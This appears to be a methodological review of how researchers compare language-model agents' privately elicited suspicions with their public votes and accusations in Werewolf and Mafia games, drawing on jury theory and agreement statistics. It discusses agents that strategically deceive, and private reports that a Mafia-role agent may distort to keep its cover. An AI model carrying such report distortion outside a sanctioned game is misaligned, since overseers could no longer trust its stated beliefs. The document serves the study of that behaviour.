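# Measuring the gap between what language-model agents privately believe and how they vote and accuse in social deduction games

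## The games, the private question and the public vote

Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 and which is also known as Werewolf, is a social deduction game. In these games, a minority with hidden roles, who usually know one another, plays against a majority that must identify them through talk and votes. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models play these games against one another. Some researchers also ask each model in private whom it suspects, and compare the answer with the vote or accusation that the other players see. A difference between the two is called a belief–action gap.

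### One round of Werewolf

The rules vary from study to study. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-player version that has all the essentials. Game Arena is a platform where Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle have models compete against one another. A moderator, here a program, secretly deals the roles: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. The Werewolves are the wolf side and the other six are the village side. Each wolf learns who the other wolf is. The other players start out knowing only their own roles.

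At night the Doctor chooses a player to protect, the Seer chooses a player and learns that player's role, and the wolves vote on a victim. The Doctor cannot choose themselves, or the same player two nights in a row. If the wolves split their votes, nobody dies. In the morning the moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors speak in turn for at most two rounds, then vote one after another on whom to exile. The player with the most votes leaves the game and the moderator reveals their role, but if the vote is tied, nobody leaves. The village side wins once both wolves are out of the game. The wolf side wins as soon as there are as many wolves as other players left.

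By the second day, the players have very unequal information. A wolf knows which side everyone is on, and a living Seer has checked two players. The Doctor may be able to infer something from a night without a death. A Villager has only the speeches, the votes and the roles of the dead to go on. The question "who are the wolves?" therefore tests inference in a Villager but not in a wolf, who is instead unsure who the Seer is and whom the village suspects.

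Other studies add roles. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses seven players, including a guard and a witch with one antidote and one dose of poison. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses nine, including three wolves and a hunter who can sometimes shoot another player when dying.

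Small rule changes can alter what a player should do with what it knows. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that under the standard eight-player rules, the Seer could reveal itself at once and let the Doctor protect it every night. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing every seat, the village side won 73.4% of 500 games. They then barred the Doctor from protecting itself or repeating a choice, let ties pass without an elimination, and rotated the order of speaking and voting, and the village side's win rate fell to 56.7%. Under the new rules, a Seer who has found a wolf has some reason to keep quiet for a while, and an observer who sees only the silence might conclude that the Seer knows nothing.

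The village's chances depend heavily on talk. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) reports 100,000 simulated games in which players voted at random and exchanged no information, and the village won 1.2% of them. When the simulated Seer announced every wolf it found and everybody believed it, the village always won. Real play falls between these extremes, and the outcome depends on which statements players believe and how they act on them.

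### How a language model plays

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the game program must send it all the information it needs for each decision. In Game Arena this prompt has four parts: the rules and the agent's role and aim; the current state of the game, including private facts such as the Seer's findings; a chronological log of the agent's observations and earlier reasoning; and an instruction for the current step, such as to vote or to write a message to the group. The model replies with two fields, private reasoning and a public action, and the program passes only the action to the other players. "Agent" here means the model together with the software that prompts it and handles its replies.

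How a prompt states the rules and aim determines what counts as a good decision. In a typical example, *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) casts the model as an expert player, then lists the roles, the phases and the conditions for winning. Game Arena's prompt adds that the team's victory comes before the agent's own survival. Without that line, a Villager who votes to protect itself may not be making a mistake.

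The game log can grow longer than a model can take in. Xu and colleagues, working with an early version of GPT-3.5, gave each agent the 15 most recent messages, some older messages that a set of rules picked out as informative, and a "reflection", a summary the model had written by answering questions about the game so far. Their agents' suspicions therefore depended partly on which messages the retrieval program selected. Newer models accept far longer prompts, though Game Arena still drops the oldest quarter of the context when a prompt is too long. Anyone who questions an agent about its vote has to give it the same context it had when it voted, because otherwise the answer and the vote are based on different information.

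Two other implementation details affect the measurement. Gao and colleagues let only the game engine hold the true roles and sent each agent plain data about the events its role allowed it to see. If an agent could look up the roles, its stated suspicions would not be evidence that it had inferred anything. Programs also have to turn a model's text into a legal move. In Game Arena, a model that repeatedly fails to produce a readable reply forfeits the turn, so a missing vote may reflect bad formatting rather than a choice.

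### Why the result of a game is not enough

Suppose a Villager votes to exile Ana, who turns out to be the Doctor, and the village loses. The Villager may have thought Ana was a wolf, or it may have correctly identified Ben as a wolf but voted against Ana because three others had already named her. The public record is the same in both cases, but the first agent needs to get better at reading the conversation, and the second at acting on what it has worked out. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) built the Mafia testbed in *MafiaScope* to make this distinction visible.

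Luck also makes wins and losses hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues note that a good decision can lose because teammates blunder later, and a poor one can win because opponents do. Playing many games averages out some of this luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had eight models play 31,472 games of Werewolf and rated each model separately as wolf, Seer, Doctor and Villager. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as Seer, and the researchers suggested that these models had difficulty sharing private information without drawing suspicion. That explanation is plausible, but a Seer can also fail by checking the wrong players, or by finding a wolf and failing to press the case, and even a large number of wins and losses can't show which of these happened.

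Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked at the votes instead. Every model scored around 0.65 for how precisely it identified its opponents and close to 1.0 for voting success. They attribute the similar scores to capable models settling on a common target during the discussion to avoid giving themselves away, so that the final vote reflects conformity more than private deduction. A model may identify an opponent correctly but vote for someone else to keep its cover. The scores alone cannot confirm this interpretation, which would require a record of what each model privately thought.

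Where no record of private beliefs exists, researchers have to assume what players believed. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) compares models with human players on about 1,200 voting decisions from 300 recorded games. Nobody had asked the humans what they thought, so the comparison rests on the assumption that a human villager votes for the player they think is most likely to be a werewolf. That may be roughly right for villagers early in a game, but it treats the gap between belief and action as zero without measuring it.

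### Five things that go by the name of belief

Researchers have obtained a "private belief" in five ways:

- Many game programs have the model write out its reasoning before it speaks or votes, and a researcher can read its suspicions off that text. The private field in Game Arena's replies is an example.
- A researcher can put a separate private question, whose text and answer the other players never see. The answer is an elicited belief, in the form of a ranking, a label or a probability; Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, used a scale from −3 (strongly village side) to +3 (strongly wolf side).
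- An agent can label its own statement after making it. In Agarwal, Rana and colleagues' *WOLF* (2025) each speaker privately marked every statement as deceptive or not, with a degree of confidence and a type of deception, such as leaving something out or making something up.
- A program can compute a rule-based belief from the events of the game without consulting the agent. Gao and colleagues kept a table of role probabilities outside the model, and in one version adjusted it for each event according to the direction in which the event pointed, the credibility of its source and a base weight.
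- With access to a model's internals, a researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a hidden fact from activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute as they process a prompt. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, took their readings at the last point before the model chose its action.

These are different quantities, although one word covers them all. Written reasoning, answers to questions and self-applied labels are all text that the model generates, so the wording of the request can influence them, and an agent with something to hide may distort them. The model writes its reasoning before it acts, so the reasoning may influence the vote as well as explain it. It may also never mention most of the players. A self-applied label describes the honesty of one sentence and does not identify a suspect.

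A rule-based belief comes from a program rather than from the agent. An agent that votes against the program's top suspect may have ignored the evidence, or it may have noticed something in the conversation that the rules missed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and do not automatically treat deviations as errors.

Activation readings raise the opposite worry, that a probe can pick up information the model carries but does not use, because researchers train it on the true answers. Sobotka and colleagues interpret their probes as recovering the most accurate information that a linear method can decode, which they say need not be belief as philosophers or cognitive scientists use the word. They also asked the same models questions in words in the same situations, and the probes were more accurate than the verbal answers in four of five tests across three kinds of game. Probe readings and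 verbal answers can therefore differ on what one model believes at one moment, and a vote might match either, both or neither.

### From win rates to private questions

The earliest studies had little need for these distinctions because they aimed to get a language model to play at all. Xu and colleagues judged their agents by how often the village side won and how many days the games lasted. The agents also learned from outcomes, using a pool of past messages scored by whether the speaker had won and how quickly. This scoring assumes that everything a winner said was good and everything a loser said was bad, which Xu and colleagues conceded may not hold in practice.

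In Werewolf Arena (July 2024), Bailis and colleagues logged each agent's private reasoning beside its votes and its bids, the numbers from 0 to 4 with which agents competed to speak next. In one game the Seer exposed a wolf called Ginger, and both wolves bid the maximum. According to their private reasoning, Ginger wanted to defend herself, and Jackson, her partner, wanted to defend her. Bailis and colleagues also polled the players after every utterance. These "synthetic votes" did not count in the game or enter the players' memories, so they were an early measure similar to the separate private question. However, players were still casting a vote, and a player who would hide its suspicion in a real vote might well hide it in a practice one. Bailis and colleagues used the synthetic votes to follow how agreement formed during a debate, and ranked the models by wins.

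Agarwal and colleagues objected in 2025 that Werewolf Arena evaluated games by their outcomes without marking which statements were lies or who caught them. For each statement, their own benchmark recorded the speaker's label and a private suspicion score between 0 and 1 from every listener. Several 2026 studies separated the questioning from the play. Karpov and colleagues questioned copies of an agent's conversation, so the agent that kept playing never saw the questions. Using 200 finished games, Yang and colleagues showed 40 configurations of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the record up to an accusation. They asked for the models' beliefs about the accuser and the accused, then revealed the accusation and asked how those beliefs had shifted. Every model saw the same evidence, but none of them voted, so their changes in belief can't be compared with their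 actions.

Game Arena, published in September 2026, still ranks models by wins, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out which model plays best. Explaining how a model plays requires the private record and some confidence in what that record means. The remaining questions are how much a gap between private belief and public action can reveal about an agent's reasoning, what distorts the private record, and whether the gap varies with the agent's role and what it stands to gain.

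## When a vote should differ from a belief, and how the difference is measured

In Mafia, a village-side player votes to get Mafia members out of the game, and its vote helps only if it changes who leaves. The rules don't reward voting for the most suspected player in itself, so a gap between belief and vote is not necessarily a fault.

### Voting for the second suspect

Suppose five players remain and one of them is Mafia. The last to vote is a villager, who thinks the Mafia member is A with probability 0.5, B with 0.4, C with 0.1 and D with 0. B and C already have two votes each. The player with the most votes leaves, and the game program breaks ties at random. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used the same tie-breaking rule for its ten-player Mafia games.

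If the villager votes for A, A has one vote and stays. B and C remain tied, so each leaves with probability 0.5, and the chance of removing the Mafia member is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If the villager votes for B, B leaves and the chance is 0.40. The villager should therefore vote for B, even though A is more likely to be the Mafia member.

The same calculation works for any vote. Count the removal of a Mafia member as 1 and any other result as 0, and the expected payoff, the average result weighted by probability, is:

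expected payoff of a vote = sum over all players j of P(j leaves, given the vote) × P(j is Mafia)

Asking an agent whom it suspects reveals only the second factor. The first factor depends on the votes cast so far, the tie rule and the votes still to come. If the other four players had split between A and B, a vote for A would have removed A and succeeded with probability 0.50, so the same beliefs would have called for a different vote. A villager who votes first has a harder problem because it must guess how the others will vote and whether its own vote will sway them.

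The rule for ties can matter just as much. Under the revised Game Arena rules, a tie lets everyone stay, so a vote for A would remove nobody. That can be the better outcome, because removing a villager hurts the village. If removing the Mafia member is worth 1 and removing a villager is worth −L, a vote for B is worth 0.40 − 0.60L and a vote for A is worth 0, so B is the better choice only while L is below two-thirds. With random tie-breaking, somebody leaves either way, and B is better at any L.

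### What the theory of juries adds

Political scientists call a vote sincere if it follows the voter's own information as though nobody else were voting, and strategic if it accounts for how the votes combine. The distinction matters for the Condorcet jury theorem, according to which a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Most proofs of the theorem assumed sincere voting. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium in their model, even when all the voters want the same outcome, because at least one voter could gain by voting differently while the others vote sincerely.

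A vote should sometimes differ from the voter's private belief, because a vote matters only when the other votes make it decisive, and how the others voted is itself evidence. Suppose three jurors must all vote guilty to convict. Guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and each juror privately receives a clue that is right 70% of the time. A juror whose clue indicates innocence puts the chance of guilt at 0.30. If the other two vote according to their clues, this juror's vote decides the verdict only when both of their clues indicate guilt. With two clues for guilt and one against, the chance of guilt is 0.70. A juror who would convict whenever that chance is above 0.50 should therefore vote guilty, against its own clue.

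*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries whose members vote strategically. In the model, requiring unanimity may lead to a high probability of both kinds of error, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. The probability of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise as the jury gets larger. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a comparable decision. Under unanimity, a large fraction of them voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information indicated innocence. The model explained individual votes well, but group decisions departed from it.

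The juror and the villager vote against their stated beliefs for different reasons. The villager gives up on a suspect it can't remove. The juror's estimate changes once it assumes its vote will decide the verdict. If someone privately asked the juror how likely guilt was, they would record 0.30, then see a guilty vote, and might conclude that the juror had ignored its belief. If they also asked how likely guilt would be if the other two had voted to convict, the answer would remove the apparent contradiction.

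How much of this applies to Mafia depends on how much the players already know of one another's information. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the jury models to allow either a mistrial or limited communication among jurors, and identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Mafia players talk at length before they vote, but some of them want the group to fail, so discussion may spread false information as easily as true. When players vote openly one after another, a late voter can also take the earlier votes into account. The probabilities in the five-player example have to be the villager's beliefs after seeing the other four votes. If a researcher asked for them before the voting began, the comparison between belief and vote would mix a change of mind with a strategic choice.

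### The cost of drawing suspicion

A vote can also change what the others think of the voter. In the games of Kao and colleagues, every player could see who had voted for whom, and the program announced the role of each player who left. Anyone who helped to remove an innocent player therefore had that on record. Allowing for this gives:

value of a vote = expected payoff from who leaves − expected cost of the suspicion that the vote draws

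Suppose that if B leaves and proves innocent, the others blame the villager for breaking the tie, and that this blame lowers the value of that outcome by b. A vote for B is now worth 0.40 − 0.60b. A vote for A decides nothing and attracts no blame, so it is still worth 0.25. Once b exceeds 0.25, the villager does better by voting for A. Its vote then matches its top suspect, but only because it is avoiding blame, so a vote that agrees with a belief can also be strategic.

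There is some evidence on how much suspicion players draw by acting against someone, though it comes from accusations rather than votes. Yang and colleagues showed village-side observers an accusation and measured the change in their suspicion of both the accuser and the accused, on a scale from −3 to +3. Across their 40 open-weight configurations, a direct accusation lowered suspicion of the accuser by an average of 0.51 when the accuser was on the village side and 0.34 when the accuser was on the wolf side.

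That changed for accusers whom the observer already distrusted. In models with at least 30 billion parameters, voicing a suspicion or accusation raised suspicion of such players by 0.39 if they were village-side and by 0.47 if they were wolves. In a preliminary test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rise for distrusted village-side accusers was 1.14. An honest villager who is already under suspicion may therefore have good reason to keep a correct suspicion to itself. These results don't fit a single fixed penalty for accusing, which would be the simplest thing to put into a formula. They also don't measure how much suspicion a vote brings on the voter, since a vote carries no argument and may come after the voter has explained itself.

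### Why Mafia players need a different measure

A Mafia player knows its teammates, so if it honestly answers a private question about who is Mafia, it gives them a probability of 1 and everyone else 0. Every vote it then casts against a villager counts as the largest possible mismatch, even though it is playing normally for its side.

The opposite error occurs when a Mafia player votes against a teammate. Suppose seven players remain, and four have already voted for Y when Y's Mafia teammate, X, casts the last vote. X can't save Y, so its vote affects only how much suspicion it draws. Voting for Y lets X claim afterwards that it helped to catch a Mafia member. X votes this way purely to look innocent, yet its recorded vote agrees perfectly with its belief about Y.

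The public record doesn't show why a player cast such a vote, and anyone looking for hidden motives can find them in innocent players too. Kao and colleagues removed the roles from transcripts of games played by GPT-4o agents and by people, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the two Mafia members. In one game it wrongly named Elliot, partly because his accusations could have been meant to divert suspicion from himself and a Mafia partner.

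A Mafia player may also keep up its pretence when it answers in private. Karpov and colleagues warn that reports from Mafia agents may be strategic. If an agent privately names an innocent player as its top suspect and then votes for that player, the measure counts the vote as matching a belief that the agent doesn't hold.

It makes more sense to ask Mafia players about things they don't know. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which players the wolves should take for the seer, the witch or the hunter, since a belief about who is a wolf is of little use to a wolf. MafiaScope, the testbed of Karpov and colleagues, includes questions about who an agent thinks suspects it and what it plans to do next. A researcher could then check whether a Mafia player's vote fits its aims. For example, the player might vote to remove someone it takes for the seer, or go along with a majority it expects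 to win anyway.

At a minimum, villagers and Mafia need separate match rates. In a seven-player game where all five villagers vote for their top suspects and both Mafia players honestly name each other as Mafia but vote for villagers, as their role requires, the match rate is 100% for villagers and 0% for Mafia. The combined rate of 5 out of 7, or 71%, could be mistaken for a moderate gap among all players.

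### Sorting the deviations

Gao and colleagues record a deviation whenever the rule-based belief ranks one player as the leading suspect and the agent chooses another. They divide deviations into three types. In a harmful deviation, the agent ignores a useful signal and damages its own side, as when a villager votes away from a strong suspect for no clear reason. In a justified override, the belief is flat or incomplete and the agent draws on other information to make a better choice. A strategic deviation is deliberate, and their example is a wolf who votes against a teammate to reduce suspicion.

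In their example of a strategic deviation, a wolf votes against a known teammate. Whether this counts as a deviation depends on what the belief is about. If it is about who is a wolf, the vote matches the belief. The vote is a deviation only if the baseline is the action that would normally help the wolves, such as voting for a villager.

Whether "override" is the right word also depends on the baseline. It fits when a vote departs from a rule-based belief, because the rules can miss things the agent noticed in the conversation. An elicited belief should already include those things. If the agent has good reason to vote against its elicited belief, it may have learned something between the question and the vote, or the question may not have captured what it thought.

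The three types also overlap, since harm concerns a vote's consequences and strategy concerns its purpose. In the five-player example, the villager's vote for B is strategic and the best available, but B is innocent with probability 0.6. Anyone who judged the vote by B's revealed role would call it a harmful deviation in six games out of ten.

Gao and colleagues present the classification as conceptual and leave automatic labelling, written rules for annotators and checks of agreement between raters to future work. Several kinds of evidence would help researchers apply it. The simplest is the difference between the probability an agent assigns to its top suspect and the probability it assigns to the player it votes for. If these are 0.26 and 0.25, a researcher learns almost nothing from a vote for the less suspected player, and Gao and colleagues say that deviations from a flat belief carry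 little information.

To identify an override, a researcher needs to find the information that justified it. If an agent votes for another player instead of the program's suspect because that player contradicted himself, removing the contradiction from the transcript and repeating the vote should make the agent vote for the program's suspect. An explanation the agent writes after the vote is weaker evidence, because it could produce a plausible one for any choice.

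Evidence that a vote was strategic should come from the agent's incentives. A plan the agent wrote privately before voting and the vote count at the time are both useful, but a more direct test would repeat the same decision with one incentive changed. If an agent votes for its top suspect in a secret ballot but not in an open one, the risk of drawing suspicion is a good explanation. If changing the rule for ties changes the vote, the agent is probably considering the vote count. If the agent instead misunderstood the evidence, neither change should affect its vote.

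Measuring the harm done by a vote requires comparing it with a different vote at the same point in the game, averaged over many continuations because the outcome of any single one depends heavily on luck. Karpov and colleagues come close to this with a tool that returns to a saved decision and replaces the voter's whole utterance with each of 19 alternatives. It then plays the game to the end once with each alternative and once with the original. In one case, the village won three of the 20 continuations and lost the one that used the original utterance. But the replacements changed the wording as well as the target, so the difference can't be attributed to the vote.

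One vote in their demonstration game is hard to classify. An agent called Gray privately labelled Logan as Mafia, correctly, and Bailey as a Villager, then voted for Bailey. All five other players voted for Gray, who was eliminated. Gray's vote could not have changed that result, so it did no immediate harm. It also had no obvious strategic purpose, and there is no sign that Gray had better information about Bailey. Gray may simply have failed to act on a correct belief, but a classification that requires harm would exclude this vote.

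A study of belief and action has to leave out votes that the agent misunderstood or never chose, because these aren't decisions about suspects. Kao and colleagues at first used the word "vote" both for the daytime elimination and for the Mafia's choice of a victim at night. A Mafia agent called Finley mistook a night vote for a daytime one and reasoned about which player seemed suspicious. Kao and colleagues changed the prompts to use "lynch" by day and "kill" by night. In the system of Gao and colleagues, a fallback program chooses a legal action when an agent's reply is unusable.

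### Match rate and chance

The simplest measure of the gap is the match rate:

match rate = votes cast for the voter's top suspect ÷ all votes compared

Gao and colleagues call this share "consistency" when the belief comes from their program. They treat it as a lower bound on how much agents use the belief, because a belief can narrow the choice to two or three players without determining the final target.

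Karpov and colleagues take the voter's ranking from the public step immediately before the vote, in the same round. They count only non-Mafia voters whose ranking covers every other living player and has a single highest score. Excluding rankings with a tie for first place avoids an arbitrary choice between top suspects, but it also removes some of the least certain voters, who might be the easiest to sway.

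The wording of the question can decide whether a vote counts as matching a belief. In the game with Gray, an agent called Bailey ranked Gray as its top suspect but, when asked a separate question at the same point, labelled Gray a Villager with a confidence of 75. Bailey later voted for Gray, which matches the ranking but not the role label.

Some matches would occur even if agents voted at random. A voter with four possible targets hits its top suspect a quarter of the time by chance, and a voter with two targets does so half the time. Match rates therefore tend to rise towards the end of a game for no interesting reason. The usual correction is:

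corrected match rate = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The result is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that occurred. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse. Artstein and Poesio explain the same formula in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) as a measure of how well two people agree when they label the same data. If the number of targets varies from vote to vote, chance agreement is the average, across votes, of 1 divided by the number of targets.

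Treating all targets as equally likely can inflate the corrected match rate. Artstein and Poesio point out that adding categories nobody uses raises the corrected score, and a player whom the whole village trusts is such a category. Suppose the observed match rate is 60% and each voter has four legal targets, but the discussion has left only two serious candidates. The corrected rate is 0.47 if chance is set at 25%, for four targets, and 0.20 if it is set at 50%, for two.

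Other coefficients estimate chance agreement from how often people use each category. If 80% of top-suspect reports and 80% of votes fall on one player, and the rest fall on another, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An observed match rate of 70% then has a corrected value of only 0.06, compared with 0.60 if chance is one in four. Player names mean different things in different games, so a researcher would have to repeat this calculation for each vote. An easier check is to compare each agent's vote with another village-side agent's top suspect from the same moment. If votes match other agents' beliefs as often as they match the voter's own, they may reflect suspicions shared by the group more than any private judgement.

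The uniform baseline is still reasonable for showing how an agent would score if it chose at random among the legal targets. It doesn't account for shared evidence or for players copying one another.

### How far the vote departs from the belief

A match rate treats every mismatch alike, whether the agent chose a close second or someone it thought almost certainly innocent. The suspicion shortfall measures the distance:

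suspicion shortfall = P(top suspect is Mafia) − P(player voted for is Mafia)

It is zero when the agent votes for its top suspect, and otherwise grows with the difference in suspicion. A researcher with information about the count can also calculate a payoff loss, the expected payoff of the best available vote minus that of the vote cast. For the villager in the five-player example, leaving out any cost of drawing suspicion, the two measures give different answers:

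| Vote for | Chance of removing the Mafia member | Suspicion shortfall | Payoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The best vote has a shortfall of 0.10, and the vote with no shortfall has a payoff loss of 0.15. Votes for A and D are equally useful because neither changes the count between B and C, even though the villager thinks A is the most likely to be Mafia and is certain that D is innocent. Payoff loss is closer to what a player should care about, but calculating it requires assumptions about later votes, the value of each player and the harm from drawing suspicion, while the shortfall requires only the reported probabilities.

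Those have to be real probabilities. In their ranking question, Karpov and colleagues ask for numerical scores without defining them as probabilities, so a difference of 20 points could be large in one agent's answers and trivial in another's. Yang and colleagues use a scale from −3 to +3, on which a researcher can count the steps between two players but can't convert them into probabilities. The probabilities should also add up to the number of Mafia members, so when there are two, two players can both be at 0.9.

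### Separating a gap from an unstable answer

If an agent gives a different top suspect each time it answers the same question, some of its votes will disagree with its reports by accident. The way to check is to ask the question repeatedly at the same point in the game, without letting the agent see its earlier answers, and compare two rates:

report–vote mismatch = share of report–vote pairs that name different players

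report–report mismatch = share of pairs of repeated reports that name different top suspects

Five answers give ten pairs. Karpov and colleagues compared such pairs at nine saved points and found that nearly half disagreed, which is enough to make the comparison worthwhile.

Suppose an agent names A in 70% of its reports and B in 30%. Two independent reports differ with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42. If the agent's vote is just another independent answer with the same probabilities, it will also differ from a report 42% of the time, so a mismatch at that rate is no reason to look for a strategy. A rate well above 42% would suggest that voting changes the agent's choice. If the agent always votes for A, its more common answer, its votes are more stable than its reports and the mismatch rate is 30%.

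Reports and votes can differ even when their mismatch rates are equal. An agent whose reports split evenly between A and B, but who always votes for A, has a mismatch of 0.50 on both measures. Repeating the vote as well as the question would reveal the difference. One can then measure it by adding up the absolute differences between each player's share of the reports and share of the votes, and halving the total. The result is 0 when the shares are identical, 1 when no player appears in both the reports and the votes, and 0.50 for this agent. Karpov and colleagues use the same calculation to find moments when suspicion shifts from one player to another during a discussion.

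Whether stated probabilities help to predict choices at all is a further question, which needs statistical tests on many decisions.

### Turning accusations into data

A vote is a name from a fixed list, but someone has to decide whether a sentence in a conversation, such as "Ben has been very quiet", is an accusation. Researchers call this coding. Before comparing accusations with beliefs, they have to define what counts as an accusation and record who made each one, whom it was aimed at and how strong it was.

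Yang and colleagues used two labels. A message "suspects" a player if it raises the possibility that the player is on the wolf side, and "accuses" the player if it says so directly. They recorded the accuser, the target and both players' roles for 1,224 messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the messages, and two of the researchers independently relabelled a sample of 150. The model's labels matched the human consensus on 144 (96%).

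That is a good result, but it needs correcting for chance. If the two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and the corrected figure would be 0.92. If nine messages in ten had the same label, chance agreement would be 82% and the corrected figure 0.78. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right because, as Artstein and Poesio note, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. The sample should also include messages that the annotator left unlabelled, to find any accusations it missed.

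Accusations are harder to code than votes because a player can accuse two people at once, repeat someone else's accusation without endorsing it, or make an accusation conditional ("if the Seer is telling the truth, it's Ben"). A coding scheme needs a rule for each of these cases. Researchers should privately ask an agent what it believes just before it speaks, because it may change its mind while the others reply.

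An accusation can name an agent's top suspect and still overstate the agent's confidence. If an agent gives its top suspect, Ben, a 0.5 probability of being a wolf and then announces that he is one, the match rate records no gap. The match rate for accusations also leaves out turns when an agent accuses nobody, which players can choose to do even though they must usually vote. A Seer who has found a wolf and says nothing would not appear in the figures. A researcher therefore also needs the share of turns in which an agent had a strong suspect and named no one.

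### Five votes, three numbers

Consider five votes by village-side players, each with four possible targets, and suspicion shortfalls of 0, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.60. Each voter had a single top suspect, so the three zeros are matches. The measures come out as follows:

- The match rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%.
- Chance is 1 ÷ 4 = 25%, so the corrected match rate is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.47.
- The mean shortfall is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.60) ÷ 5 = 0.13.

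The match rate gives the two mismatches equal weight. A shortfall of 0.05 might disappear if the researcher asked the agent again, whereas a shortfall of 0.60 separates a strong suspect from an unlikely one. The corrected rate also weights them equally, and it assumes that all four targets were equally plausible. A corrected rate of 47% doesn't mean that 47% of the votes followed the voter's belief.

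The mean shortfall reflects the size of each shortfall, but none of the five votes had a shortfall near the mean of 0.13. A single vote accounts for 92% of the total. Five votes with shortfalls of 0.13 each would have the same mean but a match rate of zero, and the agents would be regularly choosing a somewhat less suspicious player. Reporting each shortfall separately distinguishes these cases. With only five votes, one more match would raise the match rate from 60% to 80%. Even in a larger sample, votes from the same game influence one another, so a margin of error should treat whole games as the units, as Karpov and colleagues do by resampling games.

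None of the three numbers depends on the vote count. Suppose the fifth voter gave A a probability of 0.75, B 0.15, and C and D 0.05 each, while B and C were tied and A had no votes. Voting for A would have left the tie in place and removed the Mafia member with probability 0.10. Voting for B would have raised that probability to 0.15, despite a shortfall of 0.60. The vote with the largest mismatch in the set could therefore have been the best one available, and any of the three votes that matched the voter's belief could have been wasted.

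## Asking agents for suspicions during play

Calculating any of these measures requires a private ranking and a public vote from the same agent at nearly the same moment. The MafiaScope games of Karpov and colleagues provide both, and probably give the most direct measurement yet of the gap between belief and action in a social deduction game.

### Pairing a ranking with a vote

Seven agents play each game, two of them as Mafia. Whenever an agent speaks in public, the program copies the conversation that each living agent has seen so far, adds a question to the copy and saves the answer. The game continues from the originals, which contain neither the question nor the answer. A model's earlier text influences what it writes next, so if the answers stayed in its history, an agent that had just named Ben as its top suspect might vote for Ben because the name was there.

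For the role assessment question, the agent guesses each player's role or answers "Unknown", and states its confidence. For the suspicion ranking, it gives every other player a score. For the social map, it says which players it thinks trust or suspect it. On its own turn, the agent also states what it plans to do and to whom. The program has the true roles, so it can mark the role guesses right or wrong. It can also check each agent's social map against what the other agents said in private at the same point.

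The match rate uses only the ranking an agent gives in the step just before it votes. Agents keep answering questions during the voting, so a late voter's ranking may already reflect earlier votes. This prevents a change of mind during the voting from being counted as a gap between belief and vote. It also makes a match more likely, because an agent that has come to agree with the majority by then will show it in both its ranking and its vote.

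### How often the votes matched

In 30 games played in Russian by a DeepSeek model, 176 of 204 votes by non-Mafia agents (86.3%) went to the voter's top suspect. Choosing at random among the living players would have produced a match 23.5% of the time, so the match rate corrected for chance is (0.863 − 0.235) ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 0.82. Gao and colleagues instead compared agents' actions with beliefs computed by a rule-based program, not the agents' own beliefs, and found that only about 21% of actions matched the program's top suspect.

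Match rates for non-Mafia voters were different in two other batches of games. In the second batch, a DeepSeek model played some games in English and others in Russian. Karpov and colleagues analysed ten of these games, in which 28 of 47 votes (59.6%) matched. An earlier version of their paper covered all 32 games in the batch and reported a match rate of 64.9% (confidence interval 54.7% to 76.7%). If chance was about 25% here too, the corrected rate is 0.46 for the ten games and 0.53 for the full batch. The third batch used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The earlier version reported a match rate of 83.2% across 100 games, against 25.0% by chance, or 0.78 after correction.

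These figures are not a ranking of models or languages. The two DeepSeek batches differed in the wording of the questions and in the answer limit, which was 400 tokens (word fragments) in the Russian batch and 960 in the mixed one. The researchers also accessed DeepSeek through a general model name, which the provider can switch to a new version at any time.

Mafia won 17 of the 30 games in the first batch and 31 of the 32 in the second, so something did change between them. Language doesn't explain the change, since Mafia won all 21 of the English games in the second batch and 10 of the 11 Russian ones. Karpov and colleagues say an unannounced change of model is one possible cause. Whatever made the village lose so often may also have lowered the match rate, or the village may have lost partly because villagers didn't act on their suspicions.

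### What the public discussion already predicts

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat because discussion has usually narrowed the list of suspects by the time of the vote. The earlier version of the paper includes a harder test, which uses simple rules to predict each vote from the public transcript alone, such as picking the player whom the others have accused most.

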